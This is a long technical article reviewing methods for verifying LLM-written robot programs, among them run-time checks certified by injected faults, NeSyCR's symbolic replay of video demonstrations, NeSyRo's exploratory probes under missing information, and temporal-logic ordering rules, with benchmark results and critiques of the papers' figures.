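The code world raised the same small model's success rate from 49.4% to 78.2%. It is unknown how much of this gain came from rehearsal, because the experiment removed the whole code world at once, including the named facts, expected effects, progress measure and rehearsal. Isolating the effect of rehearsal would require keeping everything else and sending every version straight to the simulator. The moka pot example suggests that better records of failed trials account for at least part of the gain.

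The full system also showed gains on two other benchmarks. With self-improvement, it succeeded in 95.1% of trials on seven Robosuite tasks, compared with 81.0% for ASPIRE with Opus 4.6. On two household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, it succeeded in 96.0% of trials, compared with 88.0% for ASPIRE.

Wang and colleagues note that an agent with the strongest model almost always succeeds on LIBERO-Pro anyway, and Opus 5.5 did succeed 98.8% of the time. The main benefit on this benchmark is therefore that a small, cheap model can do most of what a large one does. Developing a task cost about $3.90, compared with about $15 for ASPIRE with Opus 5.5. Most of the saving comes from the cheaper model, since ASPIRE with Qwen3.8-Flash cost about $4.10.

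### Run-time predictions and injected faults

Rehearsal can't predict that someone will push the drawer shut while the robot is carrying the bowl, so once a program works, the agent adds a check for each subgoal, such as opening the drawer. The check takes a fresh measurement and compares it with the range expected after success and the range expected after the most likely failure. It returns "pass" if the measurement is in the first range, "fail" if it is in the second, and "unknown" if it is missing or in neither. These checks run while the robot is working, so they can't block a program before it starts.

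A wrong verdict can spoil a program that was working. Wang and colleagues therefore let a verdict influence the robot only after it has proved reliable in trials with deliberate faults. In half of the development trials, the system causes a fault, such as making the robot drop an object or pushing an open drawer back. It then compares the verdicts with what happened. A verdict is certified if it has at least five labelled cases and is correct in at least 90% of them for "pass" or 80% for "fail". The program ignores uncertified verdicts. After a certified "fail", it returns to the earliest subgoal that no longer holds.

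The first version of the drawer check counted the drawer as open if the handle was more than 0.05 m from its closed position. The injected fault left the drawer open by about 0.055 m, so the check passed a drawer that was nearly shut. Only 13 of its 20 "pass" verdicts were correct, and it wasn't certified. After the agent raised the threshold to 0.10 m, 38 of 41 "pass" verdicts and all 11 "fail" verdicts were correct. In a later test, the check detected that the drawer had moved back to 0.055 m, and the program put the bowl down, opened the drawer again and finished the task.

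Without disturbances, the run-time checks raised success on LIBERO-Pro from 78.2% to 83.4%. They helped more when Wang and colleagues disturbed the robot on six of the tasks:

| Disturbance | Code world only (%) | With run-time checks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| During an operation, such as a dropped object | 69 | 80 |
| After the program has confirmed a subgoal, such as a drawer pushed back later | 11 | 29 |

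When Wang and colleagues switched off the checks in the finished programs, success after the later disturbances fell from 29% to 14%, so most of that gain came from the checks. Even with the checks on, the robot failed in 71% of these episodes, perhaps partly because few checks could act on a failure. Only 13 of the 42 checks in these programs had a certified "fail" verdict, and without injected faults only one would have had it. ASPIRE with the stronger Claude models wasn't tested this way, so it is unclear whether their programs would have recovered without such checks.

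### Does the checker share its author's mistakes?

Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that the robot can open a drawer while holding a mug. It may then write both the faulty mug program and an effect model in which the drawer opens even when the hand is full. The program reaches its goal in rehearsal because both contain the same mistake.

Research on ordinary software shows how serious this problem can be. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five language models and asked the models to write tests for them. Tests that a model wrote after producing the faulty code exposed 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code, from the task description alone, exposed 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove this difference. The faults were mostly hard to detect, because the study excluded programs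 that failed more than half of the standard tests.

In *Coding Triangle* (2025), when a model chose the test inputs and a correct program supplied the answers, the model's programs passed at most about 5% more often than on the official tests. When the model also supplied the answers, the difference reached 40%. So the models were weaker at working out the right answers than at choosing what to test. Their tests still exposed some errors, which makes a self-written check better than none.

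Predictive Code World has the agent write the code world before the program, and these results suggest that this order is better. The same false assumption can still end up in both. Fault injection addresses this by judging the run-time checks against events in the simulator. The injected faults exposed the 0.05 m threshold, the kind of mistake that an author can repeat in a check. In new trials, certified "pass" verdicts matched the episode's outcome 96.6% of the time, compared with 70.6% for uncertified ones.

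The injected faults don't test the rehearsal, though. If the effect model is wrong, the agent learns this only in later trials, when the observed facts differ from the predicted ones. On a real robot, the mug may already have fallen by then. The final tests also used the same kinds of faults as the development trials (drops, displaced objects and parts pushed back), so the results provide little evidence of how the checks would handle a different failure. The method also needs someone or something other than the agent to decide whether a trial succeeded. In these experiments, the simulator did this, using a success test that the agent hadn't written.

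One could use the same idea to test an action model by running a trial for each precondition in which that precondition is false and all the others hold. The mug robot's four skills have two preconditions each, so eight trials in a simulator would cover them. If a skill worked reliably without one of its preconditions, that precondition would be unnecessary. Missing preconditions are harder to find because they aren't on the list. To discover that `open` needs an empty hand, someone has to let the robot try it while holding something.

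## How can a check adapt a procedure from a video to a different robot or room?

A video of a person tidying a desk shows how to do the task only for that person and that desk. The robot may have a suction cup instead of fingers, or something may be blocking the drawer it needs. NeSyCR, which Kim and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, uses a symbolic check to find the steps that won't work in the new setting and a vision-language model to replace them. The name stands for "neurosymbolic counterfactual reasoning". The method is neurosymbolic because it combines a neural network with a symbolic tool, and counterfactual because it works out what would happen if the robot carried out the demonstrated steps in its own room.

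### From video frames to actions

The vision-language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, processes views of key moments in the demonstration from three camera angles and lists the facts that hold at each moment. Its standard vocabulary has 15 predicates. Five describe objects, such as `OnTopOf(cup, table)` and `Closed(drawer)`, and ten describe the robot's hand, such as `GripperHolding(cup)` for fingers and `VacuumAttached(cup)` for suction.

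The model then compares each state with the next and proposes an action that explains the change. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the gripper closes on an orange. The preconditions are that the gripper is open, surrounds the orange and holds nothing. The effects are that it is closed and holds the orange.

A symbolic tool then applies each proposed action to the earlier state, using the usual update rule, and compares the result with the state that the model read from the next key moment:

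Φ(sₜ, aₜ) ⊨ sₜ₊₁

Here Φ is the tool, aₜ is the proposed action, and ⊨ means that the computed state satisfies the next one. If it doesn't, the model must propose another action. Kim and colleagues call the objects, predicates and verified actions together a symbolic world model. The tool is their own Python program rather than VAL.

This replay tests effects more strictly than preconditions. If an action is missing an effect, the computed state is missing a fact and the tool reports a mismatch. A precondition only has to be true just before the action, so an action with no preconditions could pass.

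### Two drawers at a right angle

In the real-robot experiment, a person in a video sorts stacked objects into two parallel drawers. On the robot's table, the drawers are at a right angle to each other, so neither can open unless the other is closed.

The model lists the facts it sees in the new scene, and the tool replays the demonstrated steps from there. Take a simplified version with a cup standing on a box. The cup belongs in the red drawer and the box in the blue one. The rule for opening the blue drawer now has an extra precondition:

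pre(open(blue)) = {HandEmpty, Closed(blue), Closed(red)}

The rule for the red drawer mirrors it. In the table, `put` stands for picking an object up and placing it:

| Step | As demonstrated | One possible repair | A repair that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `open(red)` | `open(red)` | `open(red)` |
| 2 | `open(blue)`: error, `Closed(red)` is missing | `close(red)` | `put(cup, red)` |
| 3 | `put(cup, red)` | `open(blue)` | `close(red)` |
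| 4 | `put(box, blue)` | `put(cup, red)`: error, `Open(red)` is missing | `open(blue)` |
| 5 | `close(red)` | `put(box, blue)` | `put(box, blue)` |
| 6 | `close(blue)` | `close(red)` | `close(blue)` |
| 7 | | `close(blue)` | |

The repair in the middle column fixes the step that failed but breaks a later one. The tool finds this because it continues the replay after each revision. In the real task, the stacks held more objects, and the robot had to switch between the drawers several times. The tool tests the extra precondition every time a drawer opens.

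Kim and colleagues compared this with two systems that have no such check. GPT4V-Robotics, which plans from a description of the task and images of the new scene, often tried to open both drawers at once. Statler, which uses a language model to track the state, occasionally did so too.

The model has to infer the extra precondition from the new scene, because the drawers in the video are parallel and don't block each other. If the model had overlooked the angle, the tool would have passed a procedure that opens both drawers.

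### How the model revises the steps

After an error, the model receives the failed step, its unmet preconditions, the current state, and the steps before and after. It returns a patch that specifies which block of consecutive steps to remove and what to replace it with. The limit is 10 revisions for shorter tasks and 20 for the longest, or 15 and 30 if both the room and the robot have changed.

Slides by Kim and colleagues show one task over four rounds. In the video, a person puts a magnet, silver screws, gold screws, a bracket and a box of black screws into a drawer, in that order. In the robot's scene, the magnet is already in the drawer and the black screws are scattered on the table.

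| Round | What the replay finds | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The magnet is already in the drawer | Remove the step that puts it there |
| 2 | The gripper can't pick up scattered screws | Add a step that gathers them with the magnet |
| 3 | By that step, other objects are lying on the magnet | Move the gathering step to the start |
| 4 | No unmet preconditions | None |

The repair in round 2 created the problem in round 3. None of the 15 standard predicates can express that screws are scattered, so the rules for this task use two more, `Finegrained` and `Gathered`.

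The model itself writes the preconditions and effects of any new step. The tool can confirm that the gathering step makes `Gathered(black_screws)` true only because the model listed that effect, and it can't check whether the magnet is strong enough. Unlike Kamale and Berenson's system, NeSyCR doesn't correct its rules after a simulated run, so a wrong rule remains unless it causes a contradiction in the replay.

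### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The simulated test had 440 scenarios, from 220 set-ups with two random starting arrangements each. A scenario combines two, three or four jobs, such as putting cubes into a box, sweeping chess pieces across a board, or filling a drawer and closing it. Scenarios with more jobs also have more objects. A scenario counts as a success only if the robot completes every job.

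Pooling the results that Kim and colleagues give for different kinds of change produces these success rates in per cent:

| System | Two jobs (160 scenarios) | Three jobs (160) | Four jobs (120) | All (440) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyCR | 87.5 | 73.8 | 53.3 | 73.2 |
| Statler | 65.6 | 47.5 | 26.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT4V-Robotics | 63.1 | 45.6 | 21.7 | 45.5 |
| MoReVQA | 51.9 | 39.4 | 25.8 | 40.2 |
| Critic-V | 40.6 | 31.9 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
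| LLM-DM | 47.5 | 26.3 | 16.7 | 31.4 |
| Demo2Code | 30.0 | 23.8 | 16.7 | 24.1 |

NeSyCR succeeded in 75.6% of scenarios when only the room changed, 77.5% when only the robot changed, and 64.2% when both changed. Most of the other systems were not designed to write robot code, so Kim and colleagues had to adapt them for the test.

LLM-DM is the most informative comparison because it also uses a symbolic tool. Its language model writes a complete set of action rules from the one demonstration, and a planner then searches for a new plan. LLM-DM came second to last, so adding a symbolic tool is not enough. Kim and colleagues attribute this result to deriving complete rules from a single example, which often led to invalid or illogical plans. NeSyCR keeps the demonstrated steps that still work, so it needs fewer new rules.

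This also limits how far a procedure can be adapted. NeSyCR handled tasks with up to about three more jobs than the video showed. Beyond that, its success rate dropped sharply, and Kim and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a new demonstration.

On the real robot arm, with the drawers at a right angle, NeSyCR succeeded in 87.5% of trials, Statler and GPT4V-Robotics in 50% each, and Demo2Code in none. Kim and colleagues don't state the number of trials, but their standard errors match eight per system, which would mean 7, 4, 4 and 0 successes. A lead of three successes in eight trials could easily be due to chance. NeSyCR met 98% of all goal conditions across its trials, so its one failed trial came close to succeeding.

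The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 31.14% over Statler, is the mean of a 24.77-point lead in simulation and a 37.50-point lead on the real robot. This average gives about eight real trials the same weight as 440 simulated ones, so the simulated lead is more reliable.

### Which checks matter

To see what each part contributes, Kim and colleagues removed parts of NeSyCR and tested it again on scenarios with three jobs in which both the room and the robot had changed. The standard errors fit 38 scenarios, which gives the counts in this table:

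| Version | Successes out of 38 | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 26 | 68.42 |
| Without checking revisions | 19 | 50.00 |
| Without locating failing steps | 18 | 47.37 |
| Without either of these checks | 15 | 39.47 |
| Without the verified world model | 13 | 34.21 |

The main results give 65.00% for the full system on the same kind of scenario, or 26 successes out of 40. The difference seems to come from two failed scenarios that are missing from the smaller test. The average distance between the successful procedures and the demonstration is identical in both sets of results, which supports this explanation because the same 26 successes would give the same average. The paper gives no reason for the missing scenarios.

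Without the check on revisions, the system accepts whatever repair the model proposes. Kim and colleagues report that many of these repairs sound reasonable but contradict the state, as in the middle column of the drawer example. The system had seven fewer successes without the check.

If the tool doesn't locate the failing steps, the model isn't told which steps to revise or which preconditions they violate. This led to eight fewer successes. Removing both checks led to eleven fewer, not the fifteen expected if their benefits added up, so each check partly makes up for the loss of the other.

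The version without the verified world model did worst, but it also lacked the two later checks, which the tool can't do without verified actions. It had only two fewer successes than the version that lacked just those two checks, and a difference that small could be chance. The result therefore doesn't show that the replay of the video is the most valuable check.

Statler succeeded in 52.5% of the 40 scenarios of this kind. Without its two later checks, NeSyCR reached only 39.5%, so its lead over Statler seems to depend on those checks.

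### How accurate are the facts?

The tool works with whatever facts the model reads from the images. Kim and colleagues compared GPT-5's descriptions of real scenes with the correct ones. Of the facts GPT-5 listed, 97% were true (a precision of 0.97), but it listed only 71% of the true facts (a recall of 0.71). The prompt's instruction to include only facts that the images strongly support probably contributed to this imbalance. The prompt also supplies part of the true state, so the model doesn't have to read everything from the images.

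Missed facts are most dangerous where a rule requires a fact to be absent, as some of NeSyCR's rules do. In one example, the robot may drop an orange into a container only if `Closed(hinge_lid)` is not on the list of facts. If the lid is closed but the model omits that fact, the check approves the step and the robot drops the orange onto the lid.

Kim and colleagues also corrupted the facts for every step of the demonstration:

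| Facts from the demonstration | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 65 |
| 10% of relations removed | 55 |
| 10% wrong relations added | 60 |

With 40 scenarios, these losses amount to four and two successes, which could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues say the losses are small because the repair loops handle an error in the facts the same way as a real difference between the rooms. But the test was mild, since GPT-5 misses 29% of the facts in real scenes even without deliberate corruption.

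Other systems have been much more sensitive to such errors. *SkillWrapper* (2025) traces all the planning failures in an experiment with one robot arm to two related predicates, whether the gripper was empty and whether it was holding something. In *ViPlan* (2025), Merler, Dainese and colleagues had vision-language models answer yes-or-no questions about the scene before and after each action, while a planner chose the actions. In simulated household tasks, even the strongest models were less than 90% accurate on predicates such as whether something was open. A task could need up to 120 answers, and one wrong answer could make it fail. Even if each answer had a 99% chance of being right and errors were independent, all 120 would be right only about 30% of the time. The five models in the main test completed 5% of the household tasks on average.

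NeSyCR avoids much of this accumulation because it computes the later states in the new room from its first observation of the scene. However, it has no later observations to correct a fact it misread at the start.

The symbolic tool adds almost nothing to the running time. NeSyCR took 118.23 seconds on average, of which the tool accounted for 0.01 seconds and the vision-language model for the rest. Statler took 83.96 seconds, and Critic-V, which has a model criticise and revise the plan, took 196.23 seconds.

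### From the checked procedure to the code

When the replay reaches the goal, the vision-language model translates the procedure into Python. Its prompt contains the instruction, the object names, a description of the robot's functions, and a numbered list of the steps in ordinary language, such as "Close gripper on green cylinder". It omits the preconditions and effects that the tool used. The model is told to follow the sequence, but no tool checks whether the code follows it.

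Suppose the model receives the correct procedure for the two drawers and groups similar steps together:

```python
for drawer in ["red_drawer", "blue_drawer"]:
    open_drawer(drawer)
put_in("cup", "red_drawer")
put_in("box", "blue_drawer")
for drawer in ["red_drawer", "blue_drawer"]:
    close_drawer(drawer)
```

This is valid Python, but it reintroduces the error that the tool removed. The model could also leave out a step, name the wrong object or add a step that seems implied.

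Translating the procedure into code also requires choices that the procedure doesn't specify. To close the red drawer, the code calls `grasp_handle`, `move_parallel` with a direction and a distance, and `release_handle`. If the distance is too short, the red drawer still sticks out when the blue one opens, although the verified procedure lists the red drawer as closed.

It is unclear how often the translation from steps to code goes wrong. NeSyCR failed in 118 of the 440 simulated scenarios, but Kim and colleagues don't say how many of those failures had a sound procedure and faulty code. All the systems in the comparison used the same translation method, so NeSyCR's lead must come mainly from better procedures.

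A second check on the finished code could catch many of these mistakes. One could run the program with stand-in skills and compare its calls with the verified steps, which would expose the two loops above. The system of Ahn and colleagues checks the generated code itself. Another option is to use the robot language of Chen and colleagues, in which each command corresponds to one skill, so an ordinary program could convert the verified steps into commands without a language model. Someone would have to write that conversion for every skill, including how far to push a drawer.

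## What can a check do when part of the world is unknown?

Suppose nobody has told the robot whether the drawer is locked, and its camera can't see the lock. The rule for `open(d)` now has three preconditions: the hand must be empty, the drawer must be closed, and `Locked(d)` must not be on the list of facts. `Locked(drawer)` isn't on the list, so under the closed-world assumption the checker treats the drawer as unlocked and passes the corrected mug program. If the drawer is actually locked, it won't open when the robot pulls the handle.

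An engineer could reverse the rule and require `Unlocked(d)` to be on the list. The checker would then reject every program that opens the drawer, including those that would work. If the checker can only treat a fact as true or false, the same gap in the robot's knowledge causes a false acceptance or a false rejection, depending on how the engineer words the rule.

Most planning tools assume that any fact not listed is false. The first version of PDDL had an optional open-world setting, but few modern planners support it, according to Green and Dolejsi in *Requirements (PDDL 1.2)*. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, describe planners that treat a missing fact as unknown and have to sense it. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), a robot planning system that uses vision-language models, still treats every fact as either true or false and leaves uncertain facts to future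 work.

### A third truth value

Bonet and Geffner (2011), in *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning*, found a way to express "unknown" in a form that ordinary planners can process. Each fact P gets two possible entries on the list. KP means that P is known to be true, and K¬P means that P is known to be false. If neither entry is there, P is unknown. The preconditions then refer to what the robot knows:

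pre(open(d)) = {K HandEmpty, K Closed(d), K¬Locked(d)}

| Entry on the list | What the robot knows | Verdict on `open("drawer")` |
|---|---|---|
| `K¬Locked(drawer)` | the drawer is unlocked | allowed |
| `K Locked(drawer)` | the drawer is locked | error |
| neither | nothing about the lock | undecided |

The checker hardly needs to change, because each K entry is either on the list or not. When a skill makes P true, the update rule adds KP and deletes K¬P.

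This takes much less computation than checking every possible world. According to the lecture slides *Incomplete Information*, k unknown yes-or-no facts give 2ᵏ possible starting states. The list never needs more than k entries for those facts.

The entries don't record how the facts depend on each other. Suppose exactly one of three drawers is locked, and the robot has found the top and bottom ones unlocked. The middle drawer must be locked, but no entry records this. Bonet and Geffner store such rules separately and apply them after each observation. They prove that the method loses no information if these rules always hold and no action has an effect that depends on a hidden fact. Pulling a handle to find out whether a drawer is locked violates the second condition, because the drawer opens only if it is unlocked.

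The third value also applies only to facts that the vocabulary can express. If there is no predicate for a jammed drawer, the checker has no entry for the jam, not even one marked unknown.

### Refuse, assume or look first

A checker that reaches "undecided" still has to do something with the program.

The check can reject a program unless it would work whatever the unknown facts turn out to be. A program that puts the mug on an open shelf might pass, for example. Planning researchers call the search for such programs conformant planning. But if the mug has to go into a drawer that may not open, no program passes and the robot never starts.

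A check can assume that the unknown facts are favorable. Bonet and Geffner insert assumptions into the plan as explicit steps, each about a fact that the robot will be able to observe when it reaches that step. If the observation contradicts the assumption, the system plans again. Mobile robots do something similar when they treat unexplored floor as free until they meet an obstacle. With explicit assumptions, a checker could also give a more accurate verdict, such as that the mug program passes if the drawer is unlocked.

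A check can also require the program to look first. In *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025), actions that gather information have the precondition that the answer is unknown. The planner can't predict what the robot will see, so it assumes the answer that suits the plan and plans again if the robot sees something else. The paper reports ten trials per task on photographs of real scenes, with GPT-4o judging the facts. The system emptied a drawer with unknown contents in 80% of trials and sorted hidden boxes by weight in 70%. The best alternative without an explicit "unknown" succeeded in 10% and 0%. When everything was visible from the start, the system took the shortest route every time and never looked unnecessarily.

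In the mug program, it matters where the look goes. If the robot tests the lock by tugging the handle, it needs an empty hand, so the test has to come before `grasp`:

```python
if is_locked("drawer"):      # tugs the handle
    report("The drawer is locked.")
else:
    open("drawer")
    grasp("mug")
    place_in("mug", "drawer")
    close("drawer")
```

A checker that follows both branches adds `K Locked(drawer)` to one copy of the state and `K¬Locked(drawer)` to the other, so no call in either branch depends on an unknown fact. The goal test still fails in the branch where the drawer is locked, because the mug stays on the table, so the specification has to define what the robot should do in that case.

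In *I Won't Know Until I Try*, Yuan and Holladay (2026) change the goal when a drawer turns out to be locked. Their robot pulls each handle, and the object meant for a locked drawer stays on the table and no longer counts towards the goal. Son and Baral (2001), in *Formalizing sensing actions*, distinguish the state of the world from the state of the agent's knowledge, and use sensing actions to change the knowledge. A physical test can change both, which Yuan and Holladay account for and many earlier systems did not. For example, pushing a mug to find out whether it moves also shifts it, so the grasp that the robot had planned may miss.

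The system of Yuan and Holladay therefore observes the scene again after each test, replays the remaining plan from the observed state and drops the steps that no longer work. If that leaves a gap, it plans a short sequence of actions to reach a later step. It completed 152 of 160 simulated trials, compared with 145 for a version that planned from scratch after every surprise. The gain in time was larger, with total time falling by about 65% on the harder container task, for example.

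*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in text-based worlds with hidden room connections, comparing those that assumed the missing connections with those that relied only on what they had observed. Success rates were similar. Assuming connections led to many more impossible moves but took slightly fewer calls to the language model. When the models that assumed connections also received reliable statistics about the layout, such as that one room lies west of another 83% of the time, they needed about 40% fewer calls than those that relied only on observation. But they wrote likely connections into their PDDL files almost as if those connections were certain, which would be risky with poor statistics.

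In a second set of household tasks, the pattern partly reversed. Among models that wrote PDDL, the cautious ones had more failed attempts. Huang and colleagues still recommend looking first where failures are serious or irreversible, and relying on assumptions where failures are easy to undo and prior knowledge is good. That seems right for the drawer too, since a gentle tug risks little, while a hard pull might break the drawer if it is locked.

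A robot can vary its response when part of the world is unknown. The planner in *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026) chooses between grasping an object now, getting a better view and deferring the task. It considers up to three information-gathering actions ahead, such as removing a cover or moving the camera closer. It uses probabilities, which carry more information than "unknown" but have to come from data.

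### NeSyRo: checking the code that looks

Ahn and colleagues brought the look-first approach to code policies with NeSyRo, presented at NeurIPS in 2025. The robot can run exploratory code before its main program, and both must pass the same checks.

NeSyRo first checks the whole program with a solver, Z3. GPT-4o-mini uses the instruction, the action model and the facts observed so far to write a specification and then a Python program. It revises the program until Z3 finds no mismatch with the specification.

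A program can pass this check and still assume that the drawer is unlocked. The specification and the program come from the same incomplete observations, so if the lock is missing from the observations, it may well be missing from both.

NeSyRo then goes through the program's skill calls in order and gives each call f a score:

score(f) = c(f) × p(f)

Here c(f) is a language model's confidence in the call, between 0 and 1, and p(f) is the result of a planner's check, either 0 or 1. If the score is below a threshold, the robot has to find out more before the program can continue.

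NeSyRo computes the confidence with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. It gives the model the instruction, the observations, and examples of similar calls that succeeded or failed, then computes the probability the model assigns to the call's code as the next piece of text. This measures how well the call fits the situation according to the model, and isn't a calibrated probability that the robot will succeed. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 500 examples.

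The verdict comes from the PDDL planner Fast Downward. It is 1 if the planner finds a plan that includes the call, and 0 otherwise. The score is the model's confidence multiplied by this verdict, so it is zero whenever the planner finds no such plan, however confident the model is.

Here is how the score could develop for the call that grips a drawer's handle. The numbers are illustrative, with a threshold of 0.60:

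| Situation | Handle | Confidence | Planner's verdict | Score | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the locks | middle | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | the robot tests the locks |
| The middle drawer turns out to be locked | middle | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | the model has to choose another drawer |
| The model has rewritten the call | top | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | NeSyRo moves on to the next call |

In the first row, the planner has no record of a lock and reports no problem, so only the model's uncertainty triggers a test. If the rule required a drawer known to be unlocked, the planner would report one.

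To set the threshold, Ahn and colleagues ran five exploratory trials for each skill, kept the scores of the calls that ended up well grounded, and used the lower quartile of those scores.

As described, the planner's check is weaker than forward simulation. For the faulty mug program, a planner can find a plan that opens the drawer before grasping the mug. Because that plan includes `open("drawer")`, the call could get a verdict of 1 even though it comes at the wrong point in the program. Only the comparison with the specification or the model's confidence could then reveal the wrong order.

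### How a probe works

Ahn and colleagues call the exploratory code a "safe probe". When a call scores too low, the system turns the objections into a smaller goal, such as finding out which drawers are locked. The model writes a program for that goal, and this program goes through the same solver check and scoring. If a call in the probe scores too low, that call needs a probe as well. After the robot runs the probe, the system adds the new facts to the observations, and the model rewrites the main program from the doubtful call onwards, leaving the earlier calls unchanged. The main program starts only when every call has passed.

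In one test on a real robot arm, the instruction was "Clean up the desk". NeSyRo planned a probe to see whether the drawers were empty, and the check on that probe revealed that the robot had no information about which drawers it could open. The robot therefore tested the locks first, found the middle drawer locked, and then looked inside the other two.

Another test asked the robot to put a die into a drawer in a dark room. It took three probes:

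| Probe | What the robot learned | Change to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light | where the objects are | none yet, because the locks are still unknown |
| Test the locks | the middle drawer is locked | use the top drawer instead of the middle one |
| Look inside the drawers | there is rubbish in the top drawer | take the rubbish out first |

The robot moves during all of this, so NeSyRo no longer checks everything before the first movement. VeBot makes the same compromise, but its robot looks around at the edge of the known map in the middle of the task, whereas NeSyRo's robot finishes looking around before the main program begins.

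### Results in simulation

Ahn and colleagues compared NeSyRo with five other methods in RLBench, a simulator for robot arms. The tasks involved moving objects whose identity was unclear, opening drawers that might be locked, working in the dark, and longer combinations of these. They withheld more than half of the essential observations at the "high" level of missing information, only a few at the "low" level, and an amount that varied from trial to trial at the "random" level.

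The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the four kinds of task:

| Method | High | Low | Random | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 17.5 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| With Lemur | 22.5 | 36.3 | 17.5 | 78.8 |
| With CodeSift | 25.0 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 85.0 |
| LLM-Planner | 12.5 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 61.3 |
| AutoGen | 21.3 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 72.5 |
| NeSyRo | 61.3 | 67.5 | 60.0 | 86.3 |

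LLM-Planner and AutoGen rewrite the rest of the program after an action fails. The CodeSift version follows *CodeSift* (Aggarwal, Paulovicks and colleagues, 2024), which uses language models to screen code without running it. A model summarises what the program does, compares the summary with the instruction and suggests corrections.

When no information is missing, NeSyRo and CodeSift perform almost equally well. When most of it is missing, CodeSift's score drops by 60 percentage points and NeSyRo's by 25, so NeSyRo's advantage comes almost entirely from how it handles missing facts.

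The Lemur row shows that the solver check achieves little by itself. The original *Lemur* (2023) verifies ordinary software by having a language model propose properties of a program, which automated reasoning tools then test. In this comparison, though, "Lemur" means NeSyRo without its scores and probes, which leaves Code as Policies plus the same Z3 check.

Across the three levels with missing information, the solver check raised the average success rate only from 23.3% to 25.4%. Of the twelve combinations of task and level, the rate stayed the same in six, rose in four and fell in two. With about 20 trials per combination, some of these differences are surely due to chance. The check can't be expected to help much here, because comparing a program with a specification doesn't reveal whether a drawer is locked.

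### Results on a real robot

The real-robot test used similar tasks and averaged the high and low levels of missing information. The last column shows NeSyRo with all the relevant facts supplied:

| | Code as Policies | With CodeSift | NeSyRo | NeSyRo, nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects (%) | 7.5 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 85.0 |
| Opening drawers (%) | 30.0 | 20.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Working in the dark (%) | 0.0 | 2.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
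| Longer tasks (%) | 5.0 | 7.5 | 52.5 | 60.0 |
| All tasks (%) | 10.6 | 10.6 | 57.5 | 68.8 |
| Irreversible actions | 53 | 29 | 7 | 6 |

NeSyRo succeeds more than five times as often as Code as Policies, a lead of 46.9 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "46.2%" over Code as Policies, which must also mean percentage points, since the relative gains are far larger.

Ahn and colleagues also report "86.8% executability of task-relevant actions" in the abstract, but in their slides they give 86.8% as the reduction in irreversible actions. The second description fits the table, where the number of irreversible actions falls from 53 to 7.

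CodeSift nearly halved the number of irreversible actions, such as trying to open a locked drawer without checking it first, but didn't raise the success rate. This may be partly because its programs failed to compile more often than those of plain Code as Policies, and a program that doesn't run takes no irreversible actions.

The success rate in the dark was low because the robot often failed to press the light switch accurately enough. More information about the drawers would not fix this.

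The four success rates in the last column average 63.8%, not the reported 68.8%. The reported average would be right if the rate for working in the dark were 40% instead of 20%, but Ahn and colleagues say this rate was the same with and without full information. Missing information therefore lowered NeSyRo's average success rate by either about 6 or about 11 percentage points.

### Planner's verdict or model's confidence?

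To see what each half of the score contributes, Ahn and colleagues removed one at a time and repeated the simulated tasks with missing information. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Task | Full score | Without the planner's verdict | Without the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | 67.5 | 50.0 | 35.0 |
| Opening drawers | 70.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Working in the dark | 65.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
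| Longer tasks | 45.0 | 25.0 | 32.5 |
| All tasks, as reported | 61.9 | 44.3 | 37.1 |

Removing the planner's verdict lowered the average rate by 17.6 percentage points, and removing the model's confidence lowered it by 24.8. (The rates in the last column average 39.4% rather than 37.1%, which would make the second loss 22.5 points.) The planner's verdict mattered more for drawers and longer tasks, where whether a call can work depends on the rules about locks and the order of steps. The model's confidence mattered more for unclear objects and dark rooms. A plausible reason is that a planner accepts picking up `object_3` as long as the rules allow it, whereas a language model may assign low confidence to picking up something that nobody has identified as a tomato.

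The confidence model doesn't have to be large. On the longer tasks, the success rate was 32.5% with a 1-billion-parameter model and 45% with models of 3, 8 or 30 billion parameters.

The model that writes the code makes more difference. With OpenAI's o3, the strongest model tested, plain Code as Policies succeeded in 45% of the longer tasks, the same rate as NeSyRo with GPT-4o-mini. NeSyRo with o3 reached 75%, or 85% when no information was missing. A stronger model can guess better or write some of the necessary tests into the program unprompted, but o3 still gained 30 percentage points from NeSyRo, which made it look before acting. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's best models may need less prompting to include such tests.

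## Can rules about order and safety stop harmful programs?

Suppose the mug on the table is dirty, and the goal now also includes `Clean(mug)`. The robot has two new skills. `wash(x)` works on an object in its hand, and `take_out(x, d)` gets an object out of an open drawer. The model writes this program:

```python
open("drawer")
grasp("mug")
place_in("mug", "drawer")
take_out("mug", "drawer")
wash("mug")
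place_in("mug", "drawer")
close("drawer")
```

Every call's preconditions hold, and the program ends with a clean mug in a closed drawer, so a checker that tests only preconditions and the goal passes it. But the drawer held a dirty mug for a while. A program that washes the mug first ends in the same symbolic state, so the goal test can't distinguish the two. *PLCWorld* (2026), a benchmark for programs that control factory machines, records events such as pickups and releases so that it can distinguish a valid run from an invalid one that ends in the same state.

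### Writing the rule as a formula

A rule about order needs a language that describes the whole sequence of steps. The usual choice is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for programs in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

| Operator | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| always | □p | p holds at every step |
| eventually | ◇p | p holds now or at some later step |
| next | Xp | p holds at the next step |
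| until | p U q | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it |
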